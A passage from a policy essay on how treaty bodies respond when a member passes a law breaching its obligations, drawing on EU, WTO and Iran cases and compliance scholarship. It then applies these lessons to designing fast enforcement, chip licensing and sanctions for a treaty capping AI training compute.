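Each interval starts on the date of the law or bill, except in the disputes over asylum rules, cotton and gambling. Those disputes each covered several measures, so the asylum interval starts at the first judgment and the other two start at the WTO complaint. North Korea and Syria are left out because neither broke its treaty by passing a law.

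Much of the delay came before the government faced any penalty. Poland's law was 22 months old when the fine began, and parliament rewrote part of it seven months later. The US had kept the Byrd Amendment for more than three years before anyone could retaliate, and repealed it at most about two years later. Penalties do not always bring quick change, though. By December 2026, Hungary had been incurring daily asylum fines for almost 30 months.

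International judges or WTO tribunals had ruled against all four of the laws that changed. They had also ruled against two that did not change, the asylum rules and the gambling laws. None of the seven laws without a binding decision changed in response to outside pressure. This is only weak evidence that rulings themselves work, because governments accept binding courts mainly in organisations whose money or market they value, and their reliance on that money or market could explain both the ruling and the change.

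### Vetoes, money and domestic allies

Removing the violator's veto makes a response possible but does not guarantee that it will work. Poland could not block its fine, and the US could not block retaliation over the Byrd Amendment. By 2026, however, the US could stop a WTO case by appealing, and it kept its bonus credits. Iran and its allies could not veto snapback, but the sanctions did not bring Iran back into compliance. In the disputes over chemical weapons inspections and cannabis, no member pressed for a formal penalty, so nobody tested whether the violator could have blocked one.

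The violator also has to want something that the other members can withhold. Poland and Hungary received large sums from the EU, which could deduct what they owed from those payments. American exporters and patent holders earned money in Brazil, which Brazil could restrict. But by 2025 Iran had already lost most of the trade the nuclear deal had promised, and Russia lost little when the US withheld data and visas.

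Pressure worked best where people in the country already had reasons to want the law changed. The House of Lords opposed the British clauses, and members of Congress who wanted to cut the deficit could save money by repealing the Byrd Amendment. The Polish and Hungarian opposition parties that later won power accepted the EU courts' authority. In Iran, President Rouhani opposed the 2020 law but had left office long before the sanctions returned.

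### What elections hide

Hungary repealed the main bans in its LGBTI content law six months after Viktor Orbán lost an election, so the timing alone does not show how much effect the penalties had. If the frozen EU money helped to defeat him, the penalties contributed to the repeal through the election.

Comparing how one government handled different laws is more informative. Orbán's government and Péter Magyar's each changed some laws under EU pressure and kept others. Both probably gave up the laws that mattered less to them politically, so the size of a penalty is a poor guide to its effect.

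Some changes did not need an election. The Polish government that passed the law on judges rewrote it more than a year before losing power. The British government withdrew the disputed clauses it had introduced. The US presidency changed hands three months after the Byrd Amendment became law, too early for that to explain the amendment's repeal in 2006. But none of these governments fully gave up a policy that was central to its support.

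### Why states break treaties

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether treaties need penalties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally try to comply. They argue that governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and that officials then follow the rules by routine because reconsidering every commitment would take too much time. They attribute most noncompliance to ambiguous wording, limited capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes.

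Chayes and Chayes hold that wilful violations are infrequent. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question about whether to comply. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. Their approach, known as the managerial school, relies on persuasion, better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. They acknowledge that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they defend their assumption as useful rather than proven.

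Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but attribute this to states choosing treaties that require little of them. They compare states to school orchestras that have lost rehearsal time but still make few mistakes because they now choose easier music. A treaty's "depth" is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

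Their model has two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. Each would gain by cheating while the other complied, and this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen. If a country cheats, both return to high tariffs for a number of periods. The treaty holds if:

Gain from cheating once ≤ benefit lost per period × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here n is the number of punishment periods, and δ, set at 0.95, is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. Two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% tariff cut. Even permanent punishment sustains a cut of only about 37%, because distant losses count for little today.

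The penalty in this model has to match what the violator gains, whereas WTO retaliation normally matches only what the complainant loses. Downs and colleagues suspect that political leaders want fairly weak penalties because they may one day need to break the rules to satisfy a powerful industry. They therefore prefer a penalty that prevents constant cheating but allows an occasional breach.

The evidence for this argument comes from several fields. The 1972 US–Soviet interim agreement on nuclear arms froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Until 1978, oil tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Compliance became almost perfect after a new agreement required special ballast tanks and ports could detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the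 operator about $20,000 a day.

Some demanding arms treaties lacked enforcement provisions, including the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Downs and colleagues answer that political change in the Soviet Union made these treaties less demanding than they looked. The missile treaty lasted three decades before it ended amid accusations of cheating, so both sides of the debate over enforcement can cite it.

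Laws that deliberately contradict a treaty fit the enforcement account better. A parliament that votes for a breach has shown that it can legislate, and openness cannot deter a government that publishes its own breach. The official routine that Chayes and Chayes rely on also starts to favour the breach, because officials now follow the new statute.

The managerial account still explains part of what happened. Britain's dispute ended in a negotiated settlement, and the wording of the EU's AI Act left room for dispute about Hungary's facial recognition law. After Poland's 2023 election, the government wanted to comply but lacked the capacity, because it could not get its court reforms past the president. A fine would have punished it while it was trying to fix the problem. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that ideas, prices, technology and domestic political change have done more for compliance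 than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. The repeal in Hungary is consistent with that.

### Losing the benefits of membership

Enforcement can mean denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation and membership, without using force. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, call this "outcasting". They argue that critics who call international law unenforceable are looking for police and overlook outcasting.

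The Montreal Protocol is one of their examples. Its members may trade certain ozone-depleting substances only with one another. They can suspend the trading rights of a member that breaks the limits, and all the others must then stop trading those substances with it. Retaliating by producing more of the banned chemicals would have damaged the ozone layer further, so the protocol instead makes a private benefit, trade, depend on following a rule that protects everyone.

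The method's limits match the failures in the table. It works only if other countries have benefits to withdraw, and Hathaway and Shapiro point out that Burma was already so isolated that few were left. Iran was in a similar position by 2025. The method also favours powerful states. In 2007 the US supplied 58.2% of Antigua's imports and bought 23.5% of its exports, so Antigua had far more to lose from a trade conflict. Exclusion works better when every member takes part, but the WTO lets only the complainants retaliate.

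Hathaway and Shapiro think that requiring states to take part in sanctions helps, though adopting such a rule takes broader agreement. The UN's arms embargo on South Africa was voluntary from 1963 and became mandatory only in 1977. The restored sanctions on Iran were mandatory too, but Russia and China treated them as void. Exclusion can also weaken the organisation that uses it, because members suspend the cooperation they are trying to protect. Hathaway and Shapiro think this is why most systems that use exclusion require a ruling first.

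This theory better explains why sanctions had so little effect on Iran than the size of the penalty does. It does not explain why Orbán kept the LGBTI content law while Hungary still wanted billions of euros from the EU.

### How often governments obey rulings

Studies of the WTO report different compliance rates because they count different things. Davey's *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement* reports 83% for the system's first ten years. Reich's *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system* (2017) reports about 80% between 1995 and 2015. Reich counts a government as noncompliant if a winning complainant asked to retaliate, which happened in 27 of the 141 disputes with a violation. This measure misses noncompliance when complainants, such as small countries, see no point in asking.

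*Legalization and Compliance*, by Kucik et al., uses a stricter test, looking for actual policy reforms after 158 rulings against governments over roughly the same period. Governments met the deadline in just under half of these cases. They took 485 days on average to comply, but were allowed an average of 335. Many governments therefore comply late, often without facing a request for retaliation.

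The US record also looks different depending on the measure. The US met 26 of 58 deadlines, close to the average, while the EU met 7 of 28. But Reich found that 26 of the 38 requests to retaliate targeted the US. More than a third of the complainants that won against the US requested retaliation, compared with one of the 52 that won against developing countries.

Reich's figures also bear on the dispute over ambiguity. When the parties disagreed on whether the loser had complied, WTO panels found incomplete compliance in 33 of 36 reports. He infers that many losers were unwilling or politically unable to comply, since legal doubt should have produced a more even split. The inference is reasonable, but complainants may request such panels mostly when they expect to win.

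Kucik et al. estimate that governments were 8 percentage points less likely to meet the deadline when a ruling concerned legislation. The margin of error runs from about 26 points less likely to 10 points more likely, so the study doesn't establish that legislation makes timely compliance less likely, but it doesn't rule out a large effect either. Such an effect would be plausible, because more people must agree to change a statute than to reverse a decision by officials.

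On-time compliance was more clearly related to how often a ruling extended earlier interpretations to new situations. The predicted rate was 51% when the WTO's Appellate Body made no such extensions and 23% when it made about seven. This suggests that governments resist more when they think a court is expanding their obligations, but it does not show that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers.

Other studies point to domestic politics. Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2014) found that politicised disputes were more likely to escalate at every stage of the WTO process. They concluded that treating the system mainly as a way to clarify rules and manage compliance is "probably too optimistic". Peritz, in *Delivering on Promises*, studied the WTO and the EU's Court of Justice and found less compliance where domestic industries had the political power to obstruct it.

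According to the abstract reproduced by Summary, Judgment, Peritz also compared trade after each WTO dispute with an estimate of what it would have been without a ruling, and inferred compliance if trade exceeded that estimate. She found that governments complied less when more domestic actors could block a change of policy.

*A causal loop?* (Falkner 2018) reports that the European Commission sent 986 letters of formal notice in 2016 but referred only 31 cases to the Court. At the end of that year, 95 cases were still open after a first judgment and ten after a second. These counts cover unfinished cases that built up over several years and do not give a compliance rate.

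New infringement cases at the Court fell from 212 in 2007 to 31 in 2016. Falkner warns against assuming compliance had improved, because the Commission had limited staff and was also trying to settle cases informally. She suspects it had become less willing to sue because court cases were costly and did not reliably change the behaviour of resistant governments.

### The conflicts that never reach a court

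Governments bring few of the cases they could. Kucik et al. cite more than 12,000 protectionist policies worldwide between 2009 and 2020, but only 220 WTO disputes. Many of those policies may have been lawful, so the gap does not measure undetected breaches. But compliance rates describe only the few disputes that a government thought worth the expense.

The laws in the table are even less typical, because each drew attention as an open conflict. The share of them that changed is therefore not a measure of how often pressure works. Germany dropped its plan for nationwide cannabis shops after talks with the Commission, and a government that abandons a plan after a private warning may never publish a bill. Such successes are easy to miss, so the table probably makes international pressure look weaker than it is.

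The general WTO compliance rates, by contrast, probably overstate how often resistant governments comply because, like the EU's infringement figures, they include many governments that had little reason to resist.

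## Designing the response in an AI safety treaty

A country that exempts itself from a limit on AI training could finish a prohibited run before most treaty bodies had issued their first order. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, and requires every member to keep the cap in its own law. A member passes a statute exempting "national security" models, and a company starts training one that day. If the company has 100,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second (about 40% of an H100's peak speed), together they would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and pass the cap in about 29 days.

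### Four procedures and a 29-day run

The table shows how much of the cap the run would have used by the time each kind of procedure reached an early milestone. It assumes that another member complains on the day the statute passes. For the two EU interim orders, time is counted from the request to the court, which normally follows months of correspondence.

| Procedure | Milestone | Day | Share of the cap used |
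|---|---|---|---|
| EU-style, ordinary | Reply to the first letter is due | 60 | 207% |
| EU-style, at the speed of the case on Polish judges | Interim order | 104 | 359% |
| EU-style, at the speed of the Polish logging case | Interim order | 7 | 24% |
| WTO-style | Consultations end | 60 | 207% |
| Snapback, with the full dispute stage | Sanctions return | 65 | 225% |
| Snapback, from the notice alone | Sanctions return | 30 | 104% |
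| Fast council | Ruling on the breach | 7 | 24% |

The WTO's approach works worst because it doesn't punish past harm. The member could finish the training run on day 29, repeal the statute on day 59 and keep the AI model without penalty.

Snapback would restore sanctions a day too late, even if the complaining member skipped the dispute stage. The 30-day period comes from the Iran deal, and an AI treaty could use ten days instead. But the training run could continue even after sanctions returned, because sanctions do not switch off chips.

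The fast council combines the five days for an explanation in Scher and colleagues' draft with an assumed two days for a ruling.

Seven days may still be too slow. With a million chips, the run would pass the cap in under three days. If the company had lawfully used 90% of the cap before the statute passed, it would be 14% over by day 7. A small excess may do little harm, so the aim should be to stop a run before it goes far beyond the cap. The treaty could require developers to register runs at 10^25 operations and to pause at half the cap until inspectors confirm where the run will stop.

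### Deterrence and prevention

A penalty deters a government that weighs costs against gains if:

Probability of the penalty × daily cost × days it lasts > gain from the breach

It prevents the breach only if:

Days to decide + days to take effect < days until the run passes the cap

The EU's usual fine of €1 million a day fails both tests. Suppose the government values the model at €10 billion. Even a fine that was certain to be imposed would have to run for 10,000 days, or 27 years, to match that gain. A fine with an even chance of being imposed, lasting three years, would have to be about €18 million a day. In the scenario, a fine that began on day 7 would total about €22 million by the time the run passed the cap.

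The fine is small compared with spending on AI. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to invest more than $720 billion in 2026. That is about $2 billion a day, or €1 million in less than a minute. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone. Much of this money pays for data centres that serve customers, so the comparison exaggerates the value of a single training run. But the fine is small even compared with the cost of the run. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which makes 100,000 of them worth about $3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, they lose about $2.1 million in value every day.

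A treaty can also deter breaches that would probably succeed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development but might secretly resume it, which is called a breakout. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from a breakout that the other does not answer, and 1.0 from a race. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both are in a race. A 32% chance of discovery in time makes cheating no better than complying, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

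When a parliament breaches the treaty through published legislation, the other members are certain to discover it but may not respond in time. On Gan's figures, a government would comply if it put the chance of a timely response above 32%, but would go ahead with the breach if it expected the others to hesitate.

Passing the cap is also different from gaining a decisive lead. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to overtake it if it broke the agreement at the start, 8.6 months if it did so after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The others might therefore have months to respond after day 29 if the violator started from behind, but a country level with its rivals would move ahead at once.

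### Notice of the bill

EU members must send the Commission their draft technical rules for products and online services, and normally wait three months before adopting them. An AI treaty could require 60 days' notice of any bill that affects the cap. In the scenario, this would give the other members 89 days before the run passed the cap. They could object while the government could still amend the bill, as Britain's did in 2020.

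Some parliaments would resent foreign governments vetting their bills, and a government determined to break the treaty could ignore the notice rule. Hungary's parliament passed its facial recognition law in a day. But a failure to give notice would be easy to prove, because members wouldn't have to argue over what "national security" covers. The treaty could let other members start the fast procedure on that ground alone.

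### Enactment as a breach

If the treaty requires members to keep the ban in national law, the other members can act as soon as one passes a statute that breaches this duty. Without the requirement, they could lose several of the 29 days waiting for evidence of a run.

The case against this rule is that governments often leave such powers unused. No American president is known to have refused a chemical weapons challenge inspection under the 1998 act. Heavy sanctions over an unused exemption would be excessive and might provoke the government into using it. A better rule would impose modest consequences when the law is enacted, such as an inspection and a freeze on new chip deliveries, and save heavier sanctions for the start of a prohibited run.

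The treaty can also address the worry behind the exemption. Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. A government that had rejected this arrangement would find it harder to claim that its security required a statute.

### Suspension within days

A provisional order would halt the training run while the council considered the case. Developers save copies of a model during training, so the company could resume later with little lost work. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore restrict those connections without shutting the data centre or interrupting customer services.

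A mistaken order would cost the company about $15 million in lost chip value over a week, plus staff and other costs. The treaty could compensate the company from a common fund. This cost is small if the alternative is an illegal training run that nobody can reverse.

The more serious difficulty is making the company obey. The new statute might forbid it to cooperate with inspectors, and disobeying the order would then only be a second violation. Suspension within days therefore depends on physical control, such as inspectors already on site or chips that need permission to keep running.

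The response also depends on each member having an office that can answer quickly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and that China lacks a body clearly empowered to assess frontier risks. A five-day deadline is of little use if several ministries must first agree on who replies. When joining the treaty, each member could name an office with the authority to answer.

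The other members will know about the statute but not how far the training run has progressed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes verification as essential to timely enforcement, and this is true even when a breach is openly declared. Company staff could help with verification. Scher and colleagues would void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

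### Who votes

A member accused of a breach has a reason to vote against the finding. But if the council contains only the US and China, excluding the accused leaves its main rival to decide alone. A larger council avoids this problem. If it had nine members, the other eight could vote on an accusation, and six votes might be enough for a provisional order. The accused would then need three allies to block it.

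Some council seats could go to countries that supply chips or chipmaking machines. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have interests and leverage of their own. The council would need their cooperation to cut off supplies, which they would be more likely to give if they had taken part in the decision. China would probably refuse to accept Taiwan as a member state, so Taiwan might need a separate agreement.

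Major powers may not accept a council that can outvote them. The treaty could reduce their risk by limiting the fast vote to whether the statute permits training above the cap and whether a run has started. Longer-lasting penalties could require a larger majority and a fuller hearing.

### Automatic or discretionary sanctions

Governments hesitate to impose sanctions that also hurt themselves. In Gan's model, the response to cheating is to resume AI development, and that threat is credible only if resuming is better than waiting. This condition holds in the main example. Gan also tests the model with the much higher risks from the scenario that supplies several of its other assumptions. At those risk levels, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leading country would rather wait than join it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months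 of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

An AI safety treaty should rely on penalties that the other members can impose without serious harm to themselves, not on a threat to race, because the treaty exists to prevent the dangers of racing. If some of these penalties are automatic, nobody has to organise a vote on them under pressure from the violator.

Automatic sanctions can punish a member because a clause was ambiguous or a report was false. A compromise would be to halt chip deliveries automatically on day 7 if the run had not stopped, and to resume them after 30 days unless the council voted to continue the halt. This would limit the harm from a mistake, although the violator's allies could end the halt by withholding their votes. Heavier sanctions would need a decision before they took effect.

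### Chips, cloud access and shared benefits

Stopping chip deliveries doesn't affect the 100,000 chips already in the data centre, but it helps deter noncompliance because the member's loss grows over time. If everyone else's compute doubled every six months, a member that received no new chips for a year would end the year with a quarter of the compute it would have had by keeping pace.

Expiring licences could stop the run itself. A 14-day licence renewed just before the statute passed would expire when the run had used 48% of the cap, while a 30-day licence would expire a day after the run reached the cap. *Part III* of a series on chips with built-in rules (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests a licence that needs a signature from any one of several major states. No government could then shut down a rival's chips on its own, but a violator could keep its chips running if it or an ally were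 one of those states.

Aarne and Petrie would also let chips always perform some basic tasks, such as running models that the authorities have confirmed to be safe. This would spare hospitals and businesses that depend on existing AI, and make a shutdown less frightening and easier to agree to.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes revoking licences too, and using chips that deactivate themselves after a set amount of computation. In the scenario, each chip performs 10^21 operations in 29 days. It would perform about as many serving customers at the same speed for the same time, so a simple counter on each chip could not identify the prohibited run.

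These technologies are useful because they slow a run down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends making violations far more difficult, for example by making a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long. A hundredfold increase would turn the 29 days into almost eight years, which is enough time for even the slower procedures in the table to work.

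Cloud providers can cut off a customer within hours, which works well against a member that rents its chips abroad but not against one that owns them. Shared benefits also give poorer members something to lose. *Introducing Plan A*, which summarises a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes offering other countries data centres, access to AI models and a share of the wealth AI generates. Withdrawing these benefits would hurt ordinary users who had no part in the breach and give governments a reason to build their own supply. Scher and colleagues account for the second risk by making chips easier for members to buy than chipmaking equipment. Chips typically last only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them after its government has left the treaty.

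### Duties on companies

A statute can exempt a company at home but not in the other members' courts. The treaty could require every member to penalise any company that trains above the cap, wherever it does so, and to exclude it from public contracts. If the maximum fine were 7% of worldwide turnover, as for banned practices under the EU's AI Act, a company with €200 billion in revenue could owe €14 billion. That equals about 38 years of fines at €1 million a day. A company facing such a loss might decline the government's contract even if the statute exempted it.

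Foreign penalties are a weak threat against a state laboratory or a company with few foreign customers. They are also unfair to a company whose own government orders it to train a prohibited model. The home government could retaliate against foreign companies or pass a law forbidding compliance with the penalties. For these reasons, the penalties should apply to companies that choose to use an exemption in their home country's law, with a defence for those acting under compulsion. Governments would exploit that defence, but they would have to issue an order and take responsibility for it.

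### Leaving the treaty

A right to leave the treaty makes joining less risky. Finke would not recommend one if no country outside the treaty could develop frontier AI, but expects governments to change their assessment of AI faster than they do in other fields. A government that cannot leave lawfully has more reason to legislate a breach.

The length of the notice period matters less than what the member may do during it. A member could complete four 29-day runs in Finke's four-month period. The cap should bind the member until the last day, and giving notice should not stop a case that has already begun. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty, included in Finke's survey of other agreements, keeps a withdrawing state bound while it is fighting a war. An AI treaty could similarly delay a member's departure until it had halted any prohibited run. To protect members from a hostile majority, the treaty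 could limit the delay to 90 days.

### The way back

Sanctions give a government no reason to repeal its statute if they will continue after the repeal. The treaty should therefore specify which measures will end after a repeal, and when. If the member repeals the statute before the training run exceeds the treaty's cap, all the measures could end as soon as inspectors confirm that training has stopped.

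Once the model exists, the government would have to delete it or place it under inspection and account for any copies, in addition to repealing the law. Inspectors can watch someone delete a file but cannot prove that no copy remains, so the other members might restore chip deliveries in stages over a year or more. These conditions would apply even after an election, because the danger comes from the model and would remain, though some will say that this punishes a new government for its predecessor's decision.

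### Would the major powers join?

Strong enforcement may keep out the countries the treaty most needs. The Center for American Progress thinks key groups may not engage with proposals to slow frontier development until the US or Chinese government treats the idea as a priority, or at least a possibility. It also thinks a deal must be based on mutual self-interest rather than trust.

In Gan's model, each country accepts the agreement only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the country gains from cooperating. As compute grows, a country that cheats could catch up sooner, so deterrence needs more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. Both periods are shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's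 plan, but Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so they are not forecasts.

Faster enforcement makes cooperation easier in this model. The agreement lasts 18.9 months if the other country responds without delay, 14.8 months if it needs a month to respond, and 10.9 months if it needs two. Governments that want cheaper or less intrusive monitoring therefore have a reason to accept quick decisions. Benefits also help, and the agreement lasts 25.5 months if both countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it.

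The model accounts for neither the security risk of letting rivals inspect data centres nor the loss of sovereignty. Finke thinks violations are more likely when a treaty preserves too little sovereignty. The best compromise is probably to apply strict rules to very few activities. Few organisations could train models with close to 10^26 operations, so the fast procedure could leave most companies and research unaffected.

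Members could also add powers gradually, starting with notice of bills and named contact offices, then introducing licences once they trust the technology. But a member might pass a law contrary to the treaty before the stronger powers exist.

### A country with its own chips

Perhaps no sanction would sway a government that makes its own chips and expects AI to make it dominant. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie noted that no single state had a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips. But China has its own chip designers and factories, and the US could pressure many of the countries that supply it. An embargo would slow either country but not stop it quickly.

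*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why deterrence may be weaker here than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than:

(upfront cost + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

If a strike had a 10% chance of success and would bring an immediate loss of 1, plus an expected loss of 100 from retaliation if it failed, the prize would have to exceed 910 for the strike to be worthwhile. In the paper's AI race, the winner dominates every field and the loser cannot retaliate, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters a strike. Economic penalties also become weaker, because a government that expects to be dominant within six months will count only six months of sanctions, however long the treaty says they last.

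Such a government might still hold back if it thought the run could end in disaster. Aarne and Petrie model a race in which winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance, and moving first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. In this model, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough for both sides to prefer an agreement. For the US or China, the treaty would therefore depend more on how dangerous their leaders believed AI to be than on any penalty.

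The AI Futures Project's plan tries to add a material threat by placing Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them. Friedman objects that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries, and that vulnerable infrastructure does not necessarily produce stability. The second objection is strong in a crisis, when each government might fear losing its chips and act first.

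### Mistakes and escalation

Fast procedures will produce some wrong decisions. A council with seven days to decide may misread a statute or rely on faulty intelligence. Such mistakes are tolerable if the council's first measures do little harm and can be reversed, such as slowing the connections between chips. No treaty should make cyberattacks or air strikes automatic, because the harm from a mistake would be too great.

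Slow procedures also risk escalation. If a government believes that a dangerous training run will finish in 29 days and the council needs 60, it may decide to attack the data centre. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines partly because they hoped members would wait for a ruling before using force. A working hotline and inspectors on site would make waiting easier, because the other governments could see how much of the cap remained.

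### When the cap is out of date

A member may sincerely believe that the cap no longer makes sense. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would reach a capability that once required 2.7 × 10^27. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable systems over time, but a government could argue that better safety methods justify raising it.

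The draft treaty lets its technical body test models and adjust the thresholds, subject to the council's veto, and provides for a review conference every three years. The conference alone would be too slow, since the effect of the cap could change 27-fold between meetings. The treaty could instead give members the right to a technical review within 60 days and let them publish the result. Members would have to obey the existing cap in the meantime.

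The reviewers would face pressure from companies that want a higher cap and from governments that want to hold back a rival, so not everyone would see their decisions as neutral. But the right to a review would help the council judge whether a government was acting in good faith. A government that requested a review, presented its evidence and lost might deserve a negotiated change. If it had passed the exemption without requesting one, the council could reasonably doubt that it acted because the cap was outdated.
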